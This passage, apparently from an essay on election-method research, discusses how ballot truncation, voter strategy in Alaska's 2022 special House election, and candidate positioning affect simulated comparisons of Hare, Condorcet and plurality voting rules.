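The result also depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots. In Michigan, Hare and Condorcet winners have nearly the same spread of positions when voters drop distant candidates, but not when voters shorten their ballots at random. Nobody has established which of these is closer to how voters really behave. Zhang and colleagues also simulated short ballots, and their Condorcet-consistent rules kept a large lead.

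Voters might also fill in their ballots differently under another rule. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the U.S. House, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner, but Hare eliminated him first and elected Mary Peltola over Sarah Palin. If about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. Under a Condorcet method, both Palin and Peltola would have had a reason to ask Palin's supporters to do this, since Begich would otherwise beat them. Palin did ask them to under Hare, and 36% of them ranked only her.

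#### Who runs, and where they stand

None of these models lets candidates respond to the voting rule. Darlington draws candidates at random, *Candidate Moderation* picks them from among the voters, and Zhang and colleagues list candidate strategy as something still missing from their model.

In Alaska, Palin and Peltola could also have responded to a Condorcet method by moving towards Begich's position. *Candidate Moderation* warns that if candidates generally did this, they could become nearly indistinguishable, which would make paradoxes more likely and leave a third or fourth candidate with little reason to run. Plurality also discourages new candidates. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that when voters habitually abandon their favourite for one of the two leaders, a third party finds it very hard to challenge those leaders, even with a better candidate.

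A simulation that gives every rule the same candidates measures only how well each rule picks a winner from them. Plurality might look even worse if the model included the good candidates it deters from running, while Condorcet methods might lose some of their advantage if they led all the candidates to take the same position.
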